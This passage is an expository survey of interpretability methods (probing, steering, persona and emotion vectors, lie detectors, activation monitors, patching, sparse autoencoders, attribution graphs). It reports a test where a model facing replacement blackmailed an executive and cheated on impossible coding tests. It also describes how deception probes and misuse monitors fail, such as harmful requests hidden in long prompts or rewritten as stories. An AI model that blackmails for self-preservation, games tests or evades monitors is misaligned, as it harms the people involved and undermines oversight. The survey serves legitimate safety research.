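The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe that tells plural subjects from singular ones, an automatic procedure adjusts w and b until p is high for plurals and low for singulars, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Researchers can train a probe at each layer to see where in the network the property becomes readable. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, early studies of this kind often found local properties of the text in the lower layers.

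Been Kim and colleagues introduced a related tool, the concept activation vector, in 2018. Suppose the question is whether an image classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes. The researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, and takes the vector v that points straight across the boundary to the striped side. For each picture of a zebra, the researcher then computes

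S = ∇f(h)·v

S is the rate at which the zebra score f rises as h moves towards "striped". The method reports the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, and a significance test compares this share with the results for vectors trained on random pictures. The method attributes the output to a concept the user chose instead of to pixels. Like other gradient methods, it measures only the effect of a very small step.

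### Comparing whole layers, and the convergence claim

Probes and concept vectors both need a named property. Similarity measures do without one and compare two layers, or two models, by their responses to the same inputs. Matching units one to one would be hopeless, because two networks can hold the same information in differently arranged units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed for brain data in 2008, compares distances instead. For every pair of inputs i and j, it takes

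D(i,j) = ‖h(i) − h(j)‖

Each network yields a list of distances, and the rank correlation between the two lists is the similarity score.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, starts from two tables of activations, X and Y. Each has one row per input and one column per unit, and each column has its average subtracted:

CKA(X,Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

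Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one table is a rotated and evenly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

CKA and RSA can disagree badly. In the four-case network, the hidden layer turns the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) into (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1). CKA between the input and the hidden layer is 0.69, but RSA is exactly 0. One of the two most distant pairs of inputs, (1,0) and (0,1), collapses to a single point, while the other, (0,0) and (1,1), moves further apart. CKA between the hidden layer and the output is only 0.10, even though the output is h1 − 2·h2, because CKA gives most weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot, and h1 − 2·h2 varies little.

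Much of the interest in these measures comes from the claim that different models converge on similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues trained one small image network from ten random starting points and found that CKA correctly matched corresponding layers more than 99% of the time. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models improve, even image models and text models come to represent the world in similar ways. They compared a picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models, but the agreement score reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

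Models that learn from similar human text may also agree simply because of how that text is organised. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main axis of the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and that a second axis correlates at 0.66 with ratings of intensity. They did not find this very surprising, because a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same structure. Whatever the cause, rough similarity between models is not enough to assume that a direction found in one will work in another.

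### From reading to steering

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

v = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Many researchers now state the strength as a fraction of the typical length of h, so they can compare layers and models of different scales.

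Andy Zou and colleagues combined reading and steering in *Representation Engineering* (2023), using a "top-down" approach taken from cognitive neuroscience. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) describe how this method finds a direction for honesty in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Researchers place each of a set of true scientific statements after two instructions, one to be honest and one to be untruthful. Since the statement is the same both times, any difference in the activations should come from the instruction. Researchers then use principal component analysis to find the main direction along which these differences vary. They can measure new activations along that direction, or add it to the activations and see whether the model becomes more honest.

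Steering provides causal evidence that reading alone does not, because adding a direction that is only correlated with a behaviour should not change that behaviour. However, the two sets of activations differ both in honesty and in which instruction the model is following, so it is unclear which difference the direction represents.

### Probing and steering the four-case network

The hidden layer of the four-case network has only three distinct states, because the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.

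| Property | Best linear reading | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | h2 | 4 of 4 |
| At least one on | h1 − h2 | 4 of 4 |
| Exactly one on | h1 − 2·h2 | 4 of 4 |
| a is on | none is reliable | 3 of 4 |

No probe, however complex, can recover "a is on", because it must give the same answer for (1,0) and (0,1) and will be wrong about one of them. A score of 75% comes entirely from the number of inputs that are on, though it might look like partial knowledge of a.

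"At least one on" equals h1 − h2, which is 0, 1, 1 and 1 in the four cases. Neither unit takes these values by itself, but h1 counts the active inputs, so a cut-off of ½ on h1 would sort the cases just as well. The accuracy of these two probes cannot show which direction the network uses, if it uses either. The output equals both (h1 − h2) − h2, which is "at least one on" minus "both on", and h1 − 2·h2, which is the number of active inputs minus twice "both on".

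Steering is of limited help here. The difference of means for "at least one on" is v = (4/3, 1/3). Adding v to the hidden state for (0,0) raises y from 0 to 2/3 and changes "no" to "yes". This is the expected result if v makes the network act as though one input were on. But adding v at (1,1) also raises y from 0 to 2/3, which changes a correct "no" to "yes" even though at least one input was already on. Adding any vector that isn't a multiple of (2,1) also changes y, so an effect on the output doesn't set v apart from most other directions.

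The example also shows that a probe detects only information in a format it can use. No linear probe can read "exactly one on" from the two inputs, although they contain all the information about the case. A linear probe can read it perfectly from the hidden layer, which contains less information.

### Present or used

A linear probe could fit any labeling of the four-case network's three hidden states, even a random one. Its perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that the layer represents these particular properties. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this problem.

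Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
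|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same network with only 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The accuracies on the real task are almost equal, but the larger network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn nearly anything. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have done well on the first layer only because each word's identity is easy to read there.

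Critics accepted the need for controls but disputed this control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas the control task always gives it the same tag. The best model for such a task purely memorises, so the task is a poor stand-in for language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels using the representation, which accounts for the effort of extracting a property as well as the accuracy.

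*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probing method that uses prompts in place of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe, not from the representation.

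Researchers still use control tasks, with adjustments. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will correct a direct answer when copied into it. A probe could succeed by learning only where in the reasoning an activation occurs, so one control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat that control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

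Even a selective probe leaves open whether the model needs the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the property and rerunning the model. In the linear version of the idea, one trains a probe with weights w and subtracts from every activation vector the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)·w

After removing the information a linear probe uses to read a property, researchers train a new probe on what is left and repeat both steps until no linear probe does better than guessing. If the model's predictions hardly change, it was not relying on the property. In BERT, a 2018 language model, a probe's accuracy at reading a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

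Deletion can remove too much. In the four-case network, after removing the direction (1,−1), a new probe can still read "at least one on" along (1,1). A second round of deletion removes (1,1) too, which erases the whole hidden layer, including every other property in it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a small example of a model holding information that it uses for one question but not another. When someone asks the model for the colour of grass, two internal features that both look like "green" become active. Suppressing the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second doesn't change it. The second feature turns out to concern colour codes in programming. When the question is the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changes the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

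### Persona vectors

Since 2025, researchers have applied difference-of-means directions to character traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced these "persona vectors" for traits such as evil and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that the method needs little more than a plain-language description of the trait.

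In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) write one set of prompts that brings out a trait and another that suppresses it, and let the model respond to both. A second model grades each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fall short. They then average the activations over the remaining responses in each set and subtract one average from the other.

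They then applied the method to saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Traits developed at different speeds, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from the early copies could still steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction). This supports the view that later training adjusts personas that already exist. It also means that a vector can steer well without being the only direction for its trait.

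It is less clear how finely such vectors control a model. In *PERSONA* (2026), three separate grading models all rated traits as stronger as the steering strength rose, up to a ceiling. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a more demanding test that also records the steered model's decisions, such as how much money it shares with another player. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of openly available models, found that the standard method produced no direction for some traits. A vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model sometimes served as a substitute. The audit concludes that a "slider" is a poor metaphor for these vectors and that a map of what training has encouraged or resisted is a better one.

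### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of this kind, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. To reduce interference from unrelated properties, they also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

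The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the dose from a safe to a dangerous amount changed their activity.

One experiment directly compared reading emotion vectors with steering by them. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers turned its choices into a preference score for each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with preference at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about some of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effects predicted from reading correlated with the effects of steering at 0.85. This agreement is much better evidence than a successful probe or a single steering result.

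The vectors also affected misconduct. In one test scenario, the model learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length raised the rate to 72%, while subtracting it, or adding "calm", reduced the rate to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time with it strongly boosted. In some of the boosted runs, a person reading the transcript would have seen no sign of desperation.

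Other results were less straightforward, since the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. The "angry" vector increased it up to a point, after which the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything. The experiments support a causal role for the vectors but do not trace the steps between the "desperate" vector and the decision to blackmail.

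### Lie detectors

Many safety researchers would most like to use representations to tell whether a model is being honest. Early results looked excellent. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions detected strategic deception in new settings with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes of this sort on 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, one answer came from the ordinary assistant and the other from the same model in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes did well, but the role-play instruction alone was enough to identify the false answers. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role-play instruction. In another test, they made the true answer disobey a formatting rule.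 If the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the true answer was "(13)" and the false one was "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Original instructions | Same role for both answers | True answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and untruthful instructions (Zou and colleagues) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
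| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths. They had apparently learned to detect something closer to compliance than to honesty, which confirms that the contrasting instructions were ambiguous. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe themselves, on data that included orders to give wrong answers. They designed this data to separate truth from obedience, so the probe's perfect score in the final column is unsurprising. The 0.976 is more impressive. But on another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and still scored only 0.171 when both answers shared a role, so there are probably other confusions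 that nobody has identified.

Further training of a model can also make a probe fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study in which a probe's average score on unfamiliar subjects fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although the training had never targeted the probe. The paper's own experiments suggest that the information survives. Probes trained only on cooperative contexts scored near zero at the final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of cooperative and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. This supports the school's claim about what models represent, but the better probes learned from examples of deception, so they may not detect a new kind.

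A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee good detection when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. At a false-alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the record of the agents' actions. The probe had no access to Gemini's internal state, so it must have picked up signs of deception in the record.

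### Probes as monitors on deployed models

A monitor can be useful even if it detects a property the model doesn't use, as long as its signal stays reliable on real traffic. Probes are attractive for monitoring because they use activations the model already computes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that uses a linear probe to screen every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language model. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system, and used less than one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a language model on every exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, no attacker found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

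Google DeepMind had more trouble with a plain linear probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they hid such requests in very long prompts, a probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99.13% of them, because a few harmful lines hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe that takes the highest score over short windows of text missed only 3.03%. It was nearly as accurate as a language model used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the two together did better than either alone. Disguised requests were harder to detect. The windowed probe missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. These findings informed the probes that Google has since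 deployed in Gemini.

The newest monitors use nonlinear probes to gain accuracy. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small nonlinear probe for a 501-billion-parameter model at Reflection AI. The probe carries a running memory from token to token, so each score can reflect the earlier conversation. Set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model reading the text detected 72.7%. Running the probe on one additional graphics processor slowed the system's output by 0.6%. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable weights and learned from over a million labelled passages, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the model itself represents "harmful" as a distinct property than a linear probe's accuracy would be.

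## Mechanistic interpretability: how the model computes its answer

A probe can detect a harmful request without revealing how the model gets from the request to a refusal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace the steps in between. In 2022, Chris Olah, who led much of the school's early work, compared this task to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Machine code is nearly unreadable, but it carries out a definite algorithm that a patient analyst can work out. A network's weights correspond to the program, and its activations correspond to the values the program keeps in memory as it runs. The analogy is imperfect because most compiled programs began as readable code, while nobody ever wrote a readable version of the network.

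The main reason to want the algorithm is that it covers inputs nobody has tried. Suppose someone builds a second network that gives the same outputs as the four-case network in all four cases:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The two networks give different answers on the new input a = 2, b = 0. In the original, h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so y = 0 and the answer is "no". The second gives y = 2, so its answer is "yes". Checking the outputs for the four original cases could not have revealed this difference, but anyone who knows the two algorithms can predict it.

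The philosophers Kästner and Crook make a general version of this argument in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They say most work on explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer strategy", with a separate method for each audience and situation. They argue that no number of these explanations can show the system's functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behaviour. Safety requires that knowledge because nobody can test every input in advance.

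One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Attribution would highlight the label but would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to images of a thing and to written text about it, which made the error easy to explain and to predict for other labels. A tester could also have found the problem by sticking a label on an apple, but only if they had thought to try it.

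Kästner and Crook present work by Olah and colleagues on curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, as a model of good practice. The researchers generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, sorted the neurons into families and traced the connections between them. They then used artificial curves with different colours and fills to test whether the neurons responded to curves in general or only to certain curved objects. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred, and it responded to images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences are enough to describe its algorithm.

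One objection is that large models, such as GPT-3 with its 175 billion weights, are too complicated to explain this way. Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns recur throughout a network, and that an abstract description is often enough. Another objection is that biologists still don't understand the brain after decades of similar work. The reply to this is stronger, because artificial networks are much easier to record and experiment on than brains. But the curve circuit covers only five early layers of an image classifier, so it is limited evidence about language models.

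### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" with two attention heads in different layers:

1. At the word "Sally", the first head copies information from the previous token into the residual stream. The stream at "Sally" now also carries the information that "Aunt" came before it.
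2. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer looks for an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current one. It finds "Sally" and gives that position a large attention weight.
3. The same head copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

The second head, called an induction head, follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] for any two tokens, so it also works on sequences that never appeared in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by a test on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must raise that token's score.

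They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In 34 models, they found that the heads formed at the same point in training as a sudden improvement on this measure. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they rated it as only medium.

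Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested a different ability that is also called in-context learning. They gave 12 models ten solved examples of a task, followed by a new question. Besides induction heads, they studied "function vector" heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples illustrate. The two types are mostly separate, but heads that score highly on one measure tend to score highly on the other. So when they removed the top heads of one type, they kept the top heads of the other. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads lowered it sharply.

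Induction heads still mattered more for the original measure in models above 345 million parameters, so the circuit does what Olsson and colleagues said it does. But larger models do not rely mainly on it to learn a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training, which may be why earlier experiments did not separate the effects of the two.

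The task also matters. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences whose structure they could learn only from the prompt. Removing the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made a 3-billion-parameter model perform much worse. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads made little difference.

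### Ablation and activation patching

Most of these results depend on ablation, which means removing a part of the model and checking what changes. The simplest way is to set the part's output to zero. But zero may be an unusual value for that part, and that alone may disrupt the model. Many researchers therefore substitute the part's average output over a dataset, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

Ablation also removes everything the part contributes at once. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" contains a landmark, but it is also an English sentence and a statement about a place, and a part may matter for any of these reasons. Activation patching separates them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure:

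1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every part of interest.

The experiment finds only parts that handle the difference between the prompts. A part that recognises landmarks in general would have the same activation in both runs, so patching it would have no effect. An Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead help locate the parts that represent the language.

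The direction of the copy also matters. Suppose the model answers correctly on a "clean" prompt and incorrectly on a "corrupted" one. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that part of the model is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary. If a later unit depends on both of two parts, A and B, restoring only one doesn't bring back the right answer, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either part is enough, restoring one brings back the right answer, and corrupting only one has no effect.

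The second case occurs in real models. When researchers remove certain attention heads, "backup" heads in later layers partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which the backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only about 30% of the original head's contribution.

A refinement called path patching lets the changed activation reach only one later part of the model. Researchers can use it to tell whether a head affects the output directly or through another head.

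### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every part. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces them with an estimate:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

Here a is the part's activation in the current run, a′ is its activation in the other run, and M is the output being measured, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The gradient ∇M gives the effect of a very small change in a, so the formula is exact only if larger changes have proportional effects. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every part. Nanda estimates that this takes about 30,000 times less computation than ordinary patching for GPT-2 XL, but concedes that a more selective search with ordinary patching would narrow the gap.

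The estimate multiplies a gradient by its input inside the model, and it has the same weakness where a function has levelled off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with true patching effects for connections between parts. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. *AtP* (2024) found that the method often misses important parts in attention. If a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a tiny change has almost no effect, though a large one might redirect the head completely. To fix this, the paper recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows.

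Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the response of the later network, not to the part being patched. They add a second term:

Δ ≈ ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is a′ − a, and H describes how the gradient changes as a changes. If the second term is large relative to the first, the simple estimate is unreliable. The correction requires one more backward pass, and a version that divides the change into five steps cut the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The error may also be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, so patching a few exactly can remove much of it.

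Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidates, then testing them with real patching. The testing works well for ruling out parts the estimate wrongly ranks as important, but it can't recover important parts the estimate missed.

### The weights of the four-case network

In the four-case network, one can read the algorithm from the weights: count the inputs with h1, then subtract twice the both-on detector, h2.

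Ablation and patching test this reading:

| Input | Change | h1 | h2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | none | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| (1,1) | set h2 to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| (1,0) | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (1,0) | copy h2 from (1,1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| (1,0) | copy h1 from (1,1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| (1,0) | copy both from (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

Without h2, the network outputs the plain count, 2, as the algorithm predicts. Copying h2 = 1 into the run on (1,0) lowers y from 1 to −1, which correctly shows that h2 has a weight of −2. But none of the four inputs produces −1 or the hidden state behind it, in which the count is one and the both-on detector is active. In a large model, where nobody knows which states are possible, a patch can create such a state without anyone noticing.

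The choice of ablation changes the result. Setting h2 to zero affects only (1,1), because h2 is already zero in the other cases. The average of h2 over the four cases is ¼, and substituting that value at (1,0) lowers y to ½, which is not above the threshold, so the answer becomes "no". The average is usually a safer replacement than zero, but in this network it makes the both-on detector falsely appear to contribute to the answer when only one input is on.

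Attribution patching is exact for h1 and h2 because the output is linear in both, but it fails for s, the sum inside h2 before ReLU. This sum is −1 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1). Copying s = 1 into the run on (0,0) lowers y by 2, but the gradient there is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Copying s = −1 into the run on (1,1) raises y by 2, but the estimated increase is 4.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

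Each hidden unit in the four-case network has one clear job, but most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which means that the model stores more internal features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks that compress a list of features f into fewer units x and then try to recover it:

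x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The smallest case stores two features in one unit, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first feature is on, x = 1 and the network recovers (1, 0). If only the second is on, x = −1 and it recovers (0, 1). If both are on, they cancel, so x = 0 and the network recovers neither. When each feature is on independently in 1% of inputs, both are on in only one input in 10,000, so the extra capacity outweighs the occasional error.

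Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements when features are rare. When features are common, the network gives the most important ones their own dimensions and drops the rest. They also showed that a network can do simple calculations on features in superposition, such as finding absolute values. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats interference between features as the distortion that comes with storing more of them.

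If superposition is common, single neurons are the wrong parts to study. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find the features instead. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + d

Each column of D is one direction, and each entry of z is the strength of that direction in the current input. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimise

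‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z(i)|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many dictionary entries at once. A larger λ gives simpler descriptions but loses more of the activation. For the unit that stores two features, an SAE with entries z(1) = ReLU(x) and z(2) = ReLU(−x) recovers both features, except when they cancel.

Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need a researcher to name a property in advance. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

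The loss rewards accurate reconstruction using few entries, which may not yield the parts that the model uses. Barez and colleagues list common failures, including entries that never activate, duplicate entries, and dictionaries that change with the random seed used in training. Researchers have also obtained readable entries from networks with random weights. On practical tasks, simpler methods sometimes do better than SAEs.

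### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model but not how the next MLP will transform them. A transcoder learns to imitate the MLP, predicting its output from its input through a small number of active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

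a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) · x(k))

ŷ(m) = Σ D(k→m) · a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to m

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, a(k) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(m) is the predicted MLP output at layer m. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. As with an SAE, the loss combines the squared prediction error with a penalty for active features.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside replication, reported a token accuracy of 59%.

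To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining error back in, so that the outputs match exactly. They also freeze the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. The influence of one feature on another is then linear:

influence of s on t = a(s) · w(s→t)

A source feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 therefore contributes 1.5 to its target. In an attribution graph, arrows represent these contributions, and nodes represent the active features, input tokens, possible outputs and reconstruction errors. A pruning program then removes the weakest nodes and arrows. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

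In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated features that promote the names of capitals. Both then activated features that promote "Austin". In the shorter one, "Dallas" connected directly to "Austin".

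Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is the most convincing test because many kinds of damage could prevent the answer "Austin", but few would produce the capital of the substituted state.

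In another case, Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" at that point made the model write a line that ended in "habit". The researchers found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying", so the figure is a rough guide to how often the method helps, not a measure of its accuracy.

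### The missing attention computations

Freezing the attention weights makes the graphs possible but also removes a large part of the explanation. For the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the original kind of graph shows only that "Sally" earlier in the text led to "Sally" in the output. It leaves out why the model attended to that word, which is what an explanation of an induction head most needs to cover.

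An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing two vectors, a "query" from the current position and a "key" from the earlier one. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used SAEs to write both positions as sums of features. The score then becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ a(i) · a(j) · v(i)ᵀ W v(j) + bias and error terms

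Feature i is active at the current position and feature j at the earlier one. Each v is a feature's direction, and W contains the head's weights. A positive term increases the head's attention to the earlier position, and a negative term reduces it.

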